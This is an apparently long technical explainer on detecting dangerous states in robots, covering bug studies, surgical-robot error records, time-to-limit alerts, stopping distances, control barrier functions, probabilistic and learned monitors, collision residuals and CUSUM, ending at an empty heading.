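Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, examined 885 bugs from 80 open-source projects that can run on real robots. They started with 6,813 problem reports and proposed changes, plus 17,127 completed code changes. They kept only bugs with harmful symptoms, and only if they could either reproduce the bug or see how to reproduce it from videos or images in the report. Six researchers, working in pairs, sorted the bugs by symptom and cause. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

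The researchers assigned 840 symptoms to 15 types. The most common were crashes (170), display errors (136), unreliable output from the AI (104), abnormal movements such as a jittering arm (89) and programs that stopped responding (88). Another 42 were conflicts and collisions, including some in simulation.

Watchdogs and timeouts are designed to catch crashes and unresponsive programs, which together make up 31% of the symptoms. Unreliable AI output, abnormal movements and collisions make up another 28%. In many of those cases, the software probably kept running and sending its messages on time, so a watchdog would not have reported an error. A robot's self-checks may therefore miss many of the bugs that affect how it moves, though Liao and colleagues did not test this.

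Most of the bugs came from ordinary programming mistakes. Developers had given a variable the wrong value in 174 cases (20%), left out or misused access checks in 165 (19%) and misused a programming interface in 124 (14%). Only 118 bugs (13%) had causes specific to embodied AI, and 67 of these came from the AI agents. Wrong values caused 16 of the 42 conflicts and collisions. A range check can catch an absurd value, such as an arm length of 60 metres, but not a plausible one, such as 0.5 metres instead of 0.6.

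The severity of the bugs is harder to establish. Liao and colleagues associate the symptoms specific to embodied AI with severe functional failures and physical hazards, but this is their judgement, as they did not score severity or count injuries. They report 316 of these symptoms, but the eight categories in their table add up to 348. The study reports bug counts rather than failures per hour of operation, so it cannot be used to calculate diagnostic coverage. It probably also underrepresents intermittent problems, because the researchers required evidence that each bug was reproducible.

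### Why a fault code can mislead

One cause can trigger many error codes. If the power supply of an arm with seven joints weakens, all seven drives may report low voltage and then stop communicating, which produces 14 codes for one fault. Autoware's *Diagnostics* describes how an open-source self-driving system maps which units depend on which. An ERROR from a camera spreads to the perception unit that needs its images, and an engineer can follow the map back to the camera. Without such a map, the earliest code is often the best clue, if the clocks agree. Among the 118 bugs with causes specific to embodied AI, Liao and colleagues found 32 in which one cause produced several symptoms. In 47 others, a single symptom had several causes, so even a single code may have more than one explanation.

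Error codes also describe faults in components rather than their consequences. When the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, its software registered a wheel-slip fault. In the ROS forum discussion, a developer asks how a laser scanner's driver software could determine whether a lost connection is critical. The scanner might be the robot's only way of detecting people, or an optional extra on a robot that is using only its arms. Another participant's software reports an ERROR whenever the laser scanner is missing, even when the robot has switched it off on purpose.

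One participant suggests that each level should specify what the robot may do: start new movements, finish the current one, continue with reduced capability, return to base or stop at once. This would make an error signal much more useful for preventing harm. The objection is that a single sensor has no information about whether another one covers the same area. A program that receives data from the whole robot has to decide what the robot may do, taking the task into account. A dead temperature sensor in the example arm's shoulder matters much more when the arm is holding a box beside someone than when it hangs empty.

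A watchdog program needs to receive errors faster than ordinary diagnostics deliver them. ROS has a setting that makes the program collecting diagnostics react immediately when a component's state gets worse, which helps if the watchdog reads its output. But a participant in a discussion of ROS diagnostics explains that they were meant to inform people and keep long-term records, not to trigger safety responses. Others leave safety to independent systems, such as emergency-stop switches and separate control of motor power.

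People also get used to error codes. According to one developer in the discussion, most robot developers ignore warnings as long as the robot works, and even ignore errors more often than they should because "the setup still works". This is one person's experience, but the habit is easy to explain. If restarting clears a code nine times out of ten, it is sensible to restart, and nobody finds out why the code appeared. The log should therefore keep cleared codes and count them. An increase from once a month to three times a week may be the only sign that a cable is wearing out.

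### Error signals in robotic surgery

Surgical robots have the longest public record of what happens after a robot reports an error. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) wrote software to search more than 2.9 million records from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected problems with medical devices. The software extracted information from the written descriptions, and they checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports involving surgical robots, including 144 of deaths and 1,391 of injuries. The robot did not cause all of these deaths and injuries. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) still describes the study as the most comprehensive source of such data.

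The table shows five types of malfunction. A "system error" is a malfunction that the robot detected but could not resolve on its own. A "converted" operation is one that the surgeon continued without the robot. Some reports belong to more than one type.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Converted operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |
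| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instruments moving or failing unexpectedly | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |

System errors made up only 5% of all reports but 42% of the converted operations. They also led to 231 restarts and 133 postponed operations. Only 4% of the system error reports involved an injury, compared with 17% of the reports of arcing or damaged tip covers. The data fit two explanations. One is that the error signals worked, because the robot stopped and the surgeon took over. The other is that the robot's self-checks covered the motors and electronics better than the instrument tips, where many of the injuries began.

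Stopping was relatively safe because a surgeon could finish the operation by other means, but patients could still be harmed after a correct error signal. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a case in which an electronic component failed and the robot reported a non-recoverable error. The surgeon decided to operate the camera by hand instead of switching to another surgical method. The operation took a very long time, the carbon dioxide holding the patient's abdomen or chest open escaped, and the patient was injured. The researchers also blame inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures.

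Problems detected early were much easier to deal with. Of the 1,019 operations in which a malfunction was detected before the start, staff postponed only 20 and converted 2.

The reports greatly undercount malfunctions. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated 0.46 malfunctions per 100 operations, whereas studies from individual hospitals found an average of about 3. Reporting habits also changed over the years, so a rise in reports does not show that the robots became less safe.

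Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 MAUDE reports for an estimated 15.9 million operations between January 2015 and June 2025. For every 100,000 operations, there were 55.2 reported injuries, 3.1 deaths and 21.8 conversions, compared with about 80, 8 and 45 calculated from the earlier study's totals. Some of the improvement may be real, but the robots, operations and reporting habits had all changed. Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, combined 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations and found malfunctions in 1.0% and injuries caused by them in 0.01%. Instruments malfunctioned more often than the console or the cart that carries the arms.

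These studies don't show how often an error signal appears and nothing bad follows, because staff rarely report uneventful operations. Intuitive's own records give a better idea. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, summarises a conference presentation on all 1,835,192 operations with two da Vinci models in 2022. The robot produced at least one troubleshooting message in 2.45% of them, or about 45,000. Surgeons abandoned 0.07% of all operations and converted 0.05% to non-robotic surgery, about 2,200 in total. Even if the robot produced a message in all of these, at least 95% of the operations with a message went ahead as robotic surgery. The messages were not necessarily false alarms, since staff may have fixed a real fault and carried on. But a team that can continue with the robot in about 19 out of 20 such operations has good reason to expect to continue after the next message.

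## Readings that move quickly toward a dangerous limit

The shoulder drive in the example arm reports an error only at 100 °C, when it also cuts the power. A monitor can raise an alert earlier if it tracks how close the temperature is to the limit and how fast it is rising.

### Margin and time to limit

As before, the margin is the limit minus the present reading, and the time to limit is the margin divided by the speed at which the reading rises. Suppose the gripper catches under a shelf and the shoulder motor keeps pushing. The motor is at 80 °C and heats at 0.5 °C a second, ten times as fast as when it only holds the box. Heat rises with the square of the current, so heating ten times as fast takes roughly three times the current. The margin is 20 °C, so the time to limit is 20 / 0.5 = 40 seconds.

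An alert at a fixed 85 °C gives five minutes of warning when the motor heats at 3 °C a minute, but only 30 seconds when it heats at 0.5 °C a second. Time to limit has the opposite weakness. A motor that stays at 97 °C is not getting any closer to 100 °C, so its time to limit is infinite, but a slightly heavier box could push it over. A sensible rule therefore uses both:

- Start the alert when the margin has been below 15 °C, or the time to limit below 60 seconds, for 2 seconds without a break.
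- End the alert only when the margin has been above 20 °C, and the time to limit above 120 seconds, for 10 seconds without a break.

The 2-second hold time keeps a single bad reading from triggering an alert. Without the higher values for ending the alert (the reset level), a motor hovering around 85 °C would start and stop the alert every time the reading wobbled.

If the fast heating begins at 60 °C, the time to limit falls below 60 seconds once the motor passes 70 °C. The alert comes 2 seconds later, with 58 seconds left. An alert based only on the fixed level of 85 °C, with the same hold time, would leave 28 seconds. Either alert leaves enough time if the robot needs 20 seconds to free its gripper and set the box down, but probably only the earlier one does if a worker has to walk over and help.

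### Estimating how fast a reading rises

Suppose the temperature readings come ten times a second and each is typically off by 0.2 °C, in a random direction. The simplest way to estimate the speed is to subtract the last two readings and divide by the 0.1 seconds between them. The difference is typically off by 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28 °C, so the estimated speed is off by about 2.8 °C a second. The true speed is 0.5 °C a second, so the overheating motor would appear to be cooling in roughly two out of five cases.

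Fitting a straight line through many readings works much better. The typical error of the line's slope is the error of one reading divided by √Σ(t − t̄)², where t is the time of each reading and t̄ is the average time. For the 50 readings from the last 5 seconds, this is 0.2 / 10.2, or about 0.02 °C a second. The estimated time to limit is then usually between 38 and 42 seconds.

The disadvantage is that the fitted slope lags behind the current rate, because it reflects the middle of the period the line covers. If the heating suddenly speeds up, the slope is only halfway to the new value after 2.5 seconds.

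| Method | Typical error of the speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Last two readings | 2.8 °C a second | 0.05 seconds |
| Line through 5 seconds | 0.02 °C a second | 2.5 seconds |
| Line through 20 seconds | 0.0025 °C a second | 10 seconds |

No single period suits every danger. When the arm is only holding the box, the motor heats at 0.05 °C a second, and an error of 0.02 °C a second is 40% of that rate. The 20-second line is far better for heating this slow, but it would use up a quarter of the 40 seconds available when the gripper is stuck. A monitor can calculate both lines and act on whichever gives the shorter time to the limit. Neither line removes an error that changes slowly, such as sensor drift, because that error does not average out.

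### When the rise is not a straight line

Dividing the margin by the speed assumes that the speed stays the same. Motors under a constant load usually heat more and more slowly. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) gives a simple equation for this:

C × (speed of temperature rise) = I²R_d − (T − T_E) / R

The first term on the right is the heat that the current I produces in windings with electrical resistance R_d. The second is the heat that the motor, at temperature T, loses to surroundings at temperature T_E. R is the casing's resistance to heat flow, and C is the heat needed to warm the motor by one degree. As the motor gets hotter, it loses more heat, until the two terms are equal and the temperature levels off.

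Suppose the shoulder motor is heating toward 120 °C, where it would level off, and closes about 5% of the remaining gap each minute. At 60 °C it heats at 3 °C a minute, so the simple calculation gives 13 minutes to the limit, while the equation gives 22. With a lighter box, the motor might level off at 95 °C. At 60 °C the simple calculation would then give 23 minutes, although the motor would never reach the limit. The simple calculation errs on the safe side in both cases, but these errors cause false alarms.

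The same robot's motors can keep heating up or settle at a steady temperature, depending on the software that controls them. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of controlling a robot with wheels on its legs at 1 metre a second. With the manufacturer's software, the hottest motor reached 84 °C after 34 minutes and the robot stopped. With software the researchers trained, the hottest motor's temperature levelled off at around 60 °C.

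A better forecast predicts where the temperature will level off. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that does this for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that shuts down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. The model treats the motors and the body as 13 connected masses that exchange heat. The researchers set its 22 parameters using two recordings of over four hours each and tested it on twelve others. Its predicted temperatures were typically within 1 °C of the measured ones, including on a second robot and with loads of up to 10 kg.

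When the load on a motor changes, its predicted final temperature changes much sooner than its present temperature. Ségas and colleagues calculate that 10 extra watts of heat warm a motor by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but raise the temperature at which it will level off by about 20 °C. They used these predictions to train a robot to walk in a way that spreads heat between its motors. Carrying 5 kg, it walked for 174 minutes until the battery ran down, whereas a robot trained without the predictions overheated after 19 minutes. They did not test the predictions as an alarm, but a monitor could use them to warn that a load is too heavy long before the motor is hot.

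Dividing the remaining margin by the current rate of change overestimates the time left when the change is speeding up. A humanoid tipping over behaves roughly like a broomstick balanced on its end, falling faster the further it leans. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, the lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds. Suppose it is leaning by 2°, tipping at 6.6° a second, and can no longer recover beyond 16°. The simple calculation gives 14 / 6.6, or about 2.1 seconds, but the lean reaches 16° after three doublings, which take 0.63 seconds.

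### Where limits come from

Manufacturers set most motor limits to protect the motor. *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper on a small research robot, gives cut-offs of 72 °C for one series of motors and 80 °C for another. When the researchers blocked the robot's joints with a heavy load, a motor from the first series shut down after about 30 minutes. The researchers report a limit of about 85 °C for the Go2-W, based on their own experience of when the robot stops. None of these temperatures indicates when a person is in danger, because that depends on what the robot is doing when the motor stops.

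A robot arm may overheat in summer while holding a weight it could hold all day in winter, because a motor with a fixed temperature limit can sustain less heat in warmer surroundings. *RAIPAL* (2026), on a humanoid arm, calculates the power loss that a motor can sustain as (T_max − T_amb) / R, where R is thermal resistance. It assumes a maximum temperature T_max of 80 °C and surroundings T_amb at 20 °C. In a warehouse at 35 °C, the difference falls from 60 °C to 45 °C, so the motor can sustain only 75% as much heat and about 87% as much torque.

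Limits on contact force come from experiments on people. The best-known ones are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, traced these limits to a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, because tissue tolerates a brief load better.

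The specification then converts the force into a speed. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, and requires that the energy of the impact does not compress the spring beyond the allowed force:

v_max = F_max / √(k × m), where m = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

F_max is the allowed force, k the stiffness of the tissue, m_R the robot's effective mass and m_H that of the body part. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the load. If the example arm weighs 20 kg and carries the 6 kg box, this is 16 kg. For the force, *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) applies a limit of 280 newtons to brief contact with a person's arm. Assuming a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre, the highest safe speed depends heavily on the remaining value:

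| Assumption about the person's arm | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Effective mass of 2 kg, the specification's value for a forearm | 1.05 m/s |
| Effective mass of 5.6 kg, the value in the electronic skin study | 0.69 m/s |
| Trapped against a wall, so that it cannot move away | 0.35 m/s |

Zanella and colleagues note that the specification's formula does not explicitly cover the trapped arm, and they recommend a separate calculation for it. They also note that the estimate of the robot's mass is too cautious in some postures and not cautious enough in others. The specification's forces assume a contact area of at most 1 cm². With twice that area, a robot could move twice as fast without exceeding the same pressure. A sharp tool in the gripper reduces the contact area, so the robot would have to move more slowly to stay within that pressure.

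The force limits are therefore much less certain than their exact numbers make them look. They are thresholds for pain rather than injury, so slightly exceeding one won't necessarily harm a healthy adult. But the experiments included no children or frail people. According to the specification, the data are limited and the values may change.

So far they have not. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, adopted them unchanged. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the new edition with the 2011 edition in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The part for robot manufacturers now explicitly excludes household robots, service robots that interact with the public, and applications involving mobile platforms. That part may not cover the example robot, because it has wheels, and does not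 cover a humanoid bought for home use.

Battery limits often combine a temperature with its rate of rise. In a damaged lithium-ion cell, heat can speed up chemical reactions that release more heat, a process called thermal runaway. A typical criterion for thermal runaway is a cell temperature above the rated maximum and a rise of at least 1 °C a second for several seconds. Either sign alone could be harmless. A battery in a hot van may be too warm but steady, and a cold one may warm quickly when the robot starts to work.

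The motor rule above triggers when either of its two conditions is met, while the battery criterion requires both. Requiring both makes false alarms rarer but delays the alert. By the time a cell meets both conditions, it may be too late to save the battery, though people can still move away. Setting the threshold at a lower temperature or a slower rise gives an earlier warning, but one that is wrong more often.

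### How much distance a robot needs to stop

When the danger is a collision, the margin is a distance. ISO/TS 15066 requires a robot that relies on distance for safety to keep far enough from people that it can stop before they reach it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the terms that make up this protective separation distance. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then slows at a constant rate and stops 0.3 seconds later.

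| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| The robot's movement before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| The robot's movement while it brakes | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

The allowances cover how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

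The person's movement makes up more than half the distance, so the result depends mostly on how fast engineers expect people to move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* uses a human speed of only 0.8 m/s, because its participants worked with their hands in a small space. With a robot speed of 0.3 m/s, the paper's other values and even braking, the distance is about 0.35 metres. If a person in the same space moved at 1.6 m/s, the robot would need about 0.53 metres.

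A slower robot covers less ground and also stops sooner. At 0.5 m/s, with the same brakes, the robot in the table needs 0.69 metres instead of 1.09. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) therefore uses the rule in reverse, to calculate the highest safe speed for the current distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement with two zones around the robot. The robot stops when someone enters the inner zone, and slows down in proportion to the distance when someone is in the outer zone. If the zones end at 1.09 and 2 metres, the robot moves at 45% of its normal speed when someone is 1.5 metres away.

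Someone who walks at 1.6 m/s crosses the outer zone in less than 0.6 seconds. At the speeds in the table, each extra second of reaction time would add 2.6 metres to the required distance, so a slow AI model cannot make this decision. Better tracking can reduce the distance. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites methods that continuously measure a person's position and calculate everywhere the person and the robot could be by the time the robot stops. These methods let a robot keep working when someone is only about 20 cm away.

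### Control barrier functions

An alert leaves the response to someone or something else. A control barrier function instead limits the robot's commands so that the margin cannot run out. The condition is:

speed at which the margin changes ≥ −α × margin

The constant α determines how cautious the robot is. The margin may shrink no faster than α times what remains of it. Suppose a robot drives towards a shelf and α is 0.5 per second. At 2 metres from the shelf it may approach at up to 1 m/s, at 1 metre at up to 0.5 m/s, and at 10 cm at up to 5 cm/s. As long as the condition holds, the robot never hits the shelf.

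Dividing both sides by the speed shows that the time to limit may never fall below 1 / α, which is 2 seconds here. The 60-second threshold for the shoulder motor corresponds to an α of 1/60 per second. When a command would break the rule, the monitor raises an alert, while the control barrier function replaces the command with the closest one that is allowed.

Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025) describes software that gently redirects a robot, like a force field, whereas some safety systems halt it completely. The article reports that in 2024 the US Air Force Test Pilot School used such software on an experimental jet, the X-62A, where it automatically kept pilots within set limits on area, altitude and acceleration. Andrew Singletary, who wrote the article, runs 3Laws, the company that sells the software. The article gives no figures on how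 often the software worked.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can meet the condition. A robot that approaches the shelf as fast as the condition allows has to brake at α times its speed. At 1 m/s, that is 0.5 m/s² if α is 0.5 and 5 m/s² if α is 5. A robot that needs 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 m/s can brake at only 3.3 m/s², so with α at 5 it would hit the shelf. People are harder to avoid than shelves because they move. If someone runs at the robot, the margin shrinks even when the robot stands still, and there may be no command that satisfies the condition.

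Temperature raises a different problem because it responds slowly. Ségas and colleagues describe earlier work by Qian and colleagues, who trained a walking robot with a reward for meeting a control barrier condition on its motor temperatures. The robot could carry 3 kg for 27 minutes instead of 7 minutes, but it tended to walk cautiously when its motors were cool, which made it worse on slopes and stairs.

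### Forecasting an unsafe state with ProbGuard

Some dangers involve several conditions at once, so there is no single margin to measure. For example, a robot may start a fire if it leaves the kitchen with the stove on for ten minutes, though neither leaving the kitchen nor having the stove on is dangerous in itself. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that learns from past behaviour how likely such a combination is.

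ProbGuard describes each moment by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions chosen by an expert, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe. The software then counts how often the robot went from one state to another in recorded runs. In the researchers' example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and it turned on the stove next 31 times, so the probability of this step is about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.

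The software uses the chain to calculate the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard intervenes, for instance by stopping the robot or adding a warning to the instructions of the language model that controls it.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulator. They used 30 recorded runs for each of seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule. The table shows how many seconds before the event ProbGuard raised the alarm.

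| Event | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Failure to stop at a red light, scenario 2 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Failure to stop at a red light, scenario 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Failure to stop at a red light, scenario 5 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, scenario 3 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, scenario 6 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
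| Failure to stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms in safe driving | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, is not useful because at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm in all the safe driving. Only the results at a threshold of 0.3 could help in practice. Four of those seven warnings came more than 6 seconds ahead, which is plenty of time for a car to brake, but the other three came less than a second ahead. The calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, so the warning that came 0.01 seconds ahead would actually arrive after the event. The safe driving came from only six scenarios, so a false alarm rate of 0% there does not mean that false alarms would be rare on real roads.

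Wang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how far the car is from breaking a rule. REDriver gave no warning in three of the scenarios at two of its three settings. The researchers attribute such failures to its use of one threshold for quantities as different as speed and distance. Using a probability avoids this problem, as does using time to limit, which is in seconds whatever the sensor measures.

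In simulated household tasks without a monitor, a robot controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. When the ProbGuard monitor stopped the robot at the strictest setting, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but the robot completed only 10.4% of its tasks. Adding a warning to the model's instructions worked better overall, with 14.1% unsafe behaviour and 47.7% of tasks completed. A language model can therefore often correct its plan if the warning comes early enough.

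The expert's questions limit how accurate the forecasts can be. If nobody asks whether there is a pan on the stove, the monitor can't distinguish a stove with a pan from one without. The chain also ignores everything before the present state, so a robot that has already dropped two cups gets the same forecast as one that has dropped none. Thirty runs is also a small sample. For the driving scenarios, Wang and colleagues calculate that even a modest guarantee on the probabilities would need between 185 and 1,016 runs.

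### How much warning a falling humanoid gives

Early fall detectors for humanoids compared readings such as the robot's tilt with fixed limits. *SafeFall* (2025) criticises them for needing manual calibration and accounting for only a small part of what keeps a robot balanced. Newer detectors learn from thousands of simulated falls.

Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, trained such a predictor for robots that do flips. Fifty times a second, it uses the latest joint and motion readings to estimate whether the robot will fall within the next second. In a simulation of the Unitree G1 humanoid, it detected 91.7% of falls, on average 0.416 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. Older predictors retrained on the same data gave between 0.205 and 0.316 seconds of warning.

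The researchers then tested the predictor on a real robot, the LimX Oli, in 13 side flips. Eight succeeded and five failed, and the predictor classified all 13 correctly. The average warning time was 0.544 seconds, measured to the end of a corresponding simulated flip. But with only eight successful flips, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 30%, and the researchers say the trials limit it only loosely.

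A robot can respond within half a second, which is too short for a person. Ju and colleagues trained one response that tries to land the robot on its feet and another that protects its head and hands in a fall. When they triggered these manually on the real robot, the first worked in 17 of 19 trials and the second in 12 of 16. In simulated flips with strong disturbances, the whole system reduced the share in which the robot hit its head from 27.7% to 1.6%, but it also reduced the share of flips completed from 62.1% to 59.6%.

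Ju and colleagues conclude that a robot's state alone is not enough to tell whether it is safe, because safety also depends on what the robot does next. The same applies to the overheating arm, where forty seconds is enough time if the robot can put the box down but not if the gripper is stuck.

A standing robot gives more warning. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) simulated pushes against the back of Digit, a 1.6-metre humanoid. Their software predicted falls 1.17 seconds ahead on average, and switching to a different controller prevented 97% of them. The software also estimated the time left before a fall, with an error of at most 0.09 seconds for pushes like those in its training. For straight pushes from other directions, the estimate was off by as much as 1.79 seconds, even though the remaining time was at most one second. Additional training with angled pushes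 against the robot's sides and front reduced the largest error for straight pushes to 0.23 seconds. A learned estimate of the time to a limit can therefore be very accurate in situations like its training but still be useless in new ones.

### Dangers that time to limit misses

Some dangers arrive too suddenly for any trend to show them. About 30 minutes into an outdoor course, the Go2-W's wheels became entangled with another robot's. The motors kept pushing until the robot was free, and their temperature rose sharply. A monitor could have detected the rise once it began, but it could not have predicted the collision from earlier temperatures. A knock against a worker's hand is over in 20 milliseconds, so the first reading that shows it may already be above the limit. Only distance sensors, low speeds and soft surfaces help against such knocks.

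A slow sensor also shortens the warning. If the temperature reading lags by 10 seconds, only 30 of the calculated 40 seconds remain. Fitting a line to the readings cannot correct this, because every reading is late by the same amount. If engineers know the lag, they can subtract it from the time to limit.

A limit that works in one situation can also be wrong in another. If the example arm pushes with the same force against a worker's sleeve and against a hand trapped behind the box, the force reading and its margin are the same in both cases. To choose the right limit, the software has to know where the person is and what the gripper holds, and the joint readings don't include this information.

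Many kinds of harm don't move any reading toward a limit. A robot may set a heavy box down in front of a fire exit, or stack it where it will fall on someone an hour later. Every temperature, force and distance stays well within its limits, and the time to limit is infinite throughout. ProbGuard could catch the blocked exit only if an expert had thought to include it and the robot's cameras could recognise a fire exit.

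## Detecting patterns that differ from normal operation

Suppose the example arm is swinging back with an empty gripper and its elbow presses against a worker. The motors draw more current than usual for this movement, but less than they need to lift a heavy box. No component is faulty, and the current is far below its limit. A monitor can detect the contact only by comparing the current with what is expected for this movement. The expected current can come from a physical model of the robot or from nominal data, which are records of the robot's normal operation.

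### Comparing measured and predicted motion

A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts. To detect a collision, software could compare a joint's acceleration with the acceleration the motor's torque should produce. But it would usually have to calculate the acceleration from successive speed readings, and small errors in those readings would make the result unreliable. The momentum observer, which the roboticists Alessandro De Luca and Raffaella Mattone developed in the early 2000s, avoids this problem.

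A joint's momentum is its inertia multiplied by its speed of rotation. Torque changes momentum in a predictable way. For a single joint with constant inertia, the software repeats three steps at every reading:

1. Calculate the actual momentum from the measured speed.
2. Calculate the momentum the joint should have, by adding up the motor's torque over time and subtracting what gravity and friction take away.
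3. Attribute any difference to a push from outside, and update the estimate of that push.

As a formula:

r = K × [p − p₀ − ∫ (τ_motor − τ_load + r) dt]

Here r is the estimated outside torque, p the current momentum, p₀ the momentum at the start, and τ_load the torque that gravity and friction take up. K determines how fast r follows the actual outside torque. If a constant outside torque begins, r reaches 63% of it after 1/K seconds.

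Suppose K is 50 per second and the elbow, half a metre from the shoulder, hits the worker with 100 newtons. The impact puts an outside torque of 50 newton-metres on the shoulder. The residual passes an alert threshold of 15 newton-metres after 7 milliseconds and reaches about 32 newton-metres after 20 milliseconds, so even the brief knock from earlier sections would trigger an alert.

The threshold can't be much lower, because the model is never exact. If the gripper holds a 7 kg box and the software is set for 6 kg, the residual settles at about 5 newton-metres although nobody is touching the arm. Friction in a cold gearbox adds more. Contact close to the joint is also hard to detect, because a force of 100 newtons applied 10 cm from the shoulder produces only 10 newton-metres, which is below the threshold.

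### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

Some dangers produce residuals too small to stand out in any single reading. Suppose a brake on the shoulder joint no longer releases fully and drags a little. Once a minute, the monitor compares the average motor current with the predicted current. Random variation typically makes the two differ by 0.4 amperes (A), and the dragging brake adds another 0.4 A.

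CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total S and updates it with each residual:

new S = max(0, old S + residual − k)

The monitor raises an alert when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the deviation that engineers want to detect, so here it is 0.2 A. During normal operation, the allowance keeps bringing S back to zero. With the dragging brake, S grows by an average of 0.2 A a minute. For example, if S starts at zero and the residuals are 0.5, −0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 A, S becomes 0.3, 0, 0.5 and 0.7 A.

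The table compares CUSUM with an alert on single readings. The figures are approximate and based on the assumption that the random differences are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Average time to detect the brake | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 2 A | 10 minutes | 16 hours |
| CUSUM, h = 4 A | 20 minutes | 2,400 hours |
| Any single residual above 1.74 A | 40 hours | 2,400 hours |

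Doubling CUSUM's threshold doubles the detection delay but makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. At the same false-alarm rate, the rule that checks each reading separately takes 40 hours of operation to detect what CUSUM detects in 20 minutes.

In practice, residuals are rarely independent. A gearbox that is stiff now will still be stiff in a minute, so errors in the same direction tend to come in runs, and false alarms are more common than the table indicates. CUSUM also adds up the model's errors. If the load is heavier than the weight set in the software, S may rise just as it does when a brake drags.

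### Distance from nominal data

A robot's readings usually change together, such as the shoulder motor's current and how fast the motor heats up. A monitor that checks each channel separately will miss cases where both values are ordinary but the combination is not.

The Mahalanobis distance takes these relationships into account. For two channels, it is:

d = √[(a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here a and b are the number of standard deviations (a measure of normal variation) each reading lies above or below its average, and ρ is the correlation between the channels, where 1 means they always rise and fall together. Suppose ρ is 0.95 for current and heating speed. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, d is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the current is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the heating speed is 1.5 below, d is 9.5. It is very unusual for a motor to heat more slowly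 when it works harder, and the most likely explanation is a failing temperature sensor.

This number can serve as an anomaly score, which measures how far an observation lies from nominal data. The software has to estimate 861 correlations among the arm's 42 channels, so it needs plenty of nominal data. The method also assumes that normal readings form a single cloud around their average. But if the arm is always either resting or lifting, the average is a state that never occurs in normal operation, yet it would get the lowest anomaly score. Measuring the distance to the most similar nominal records instead of the average solves this problem, but the software then has to store the nominal records and search them.

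### Learned reconstruction and prediction

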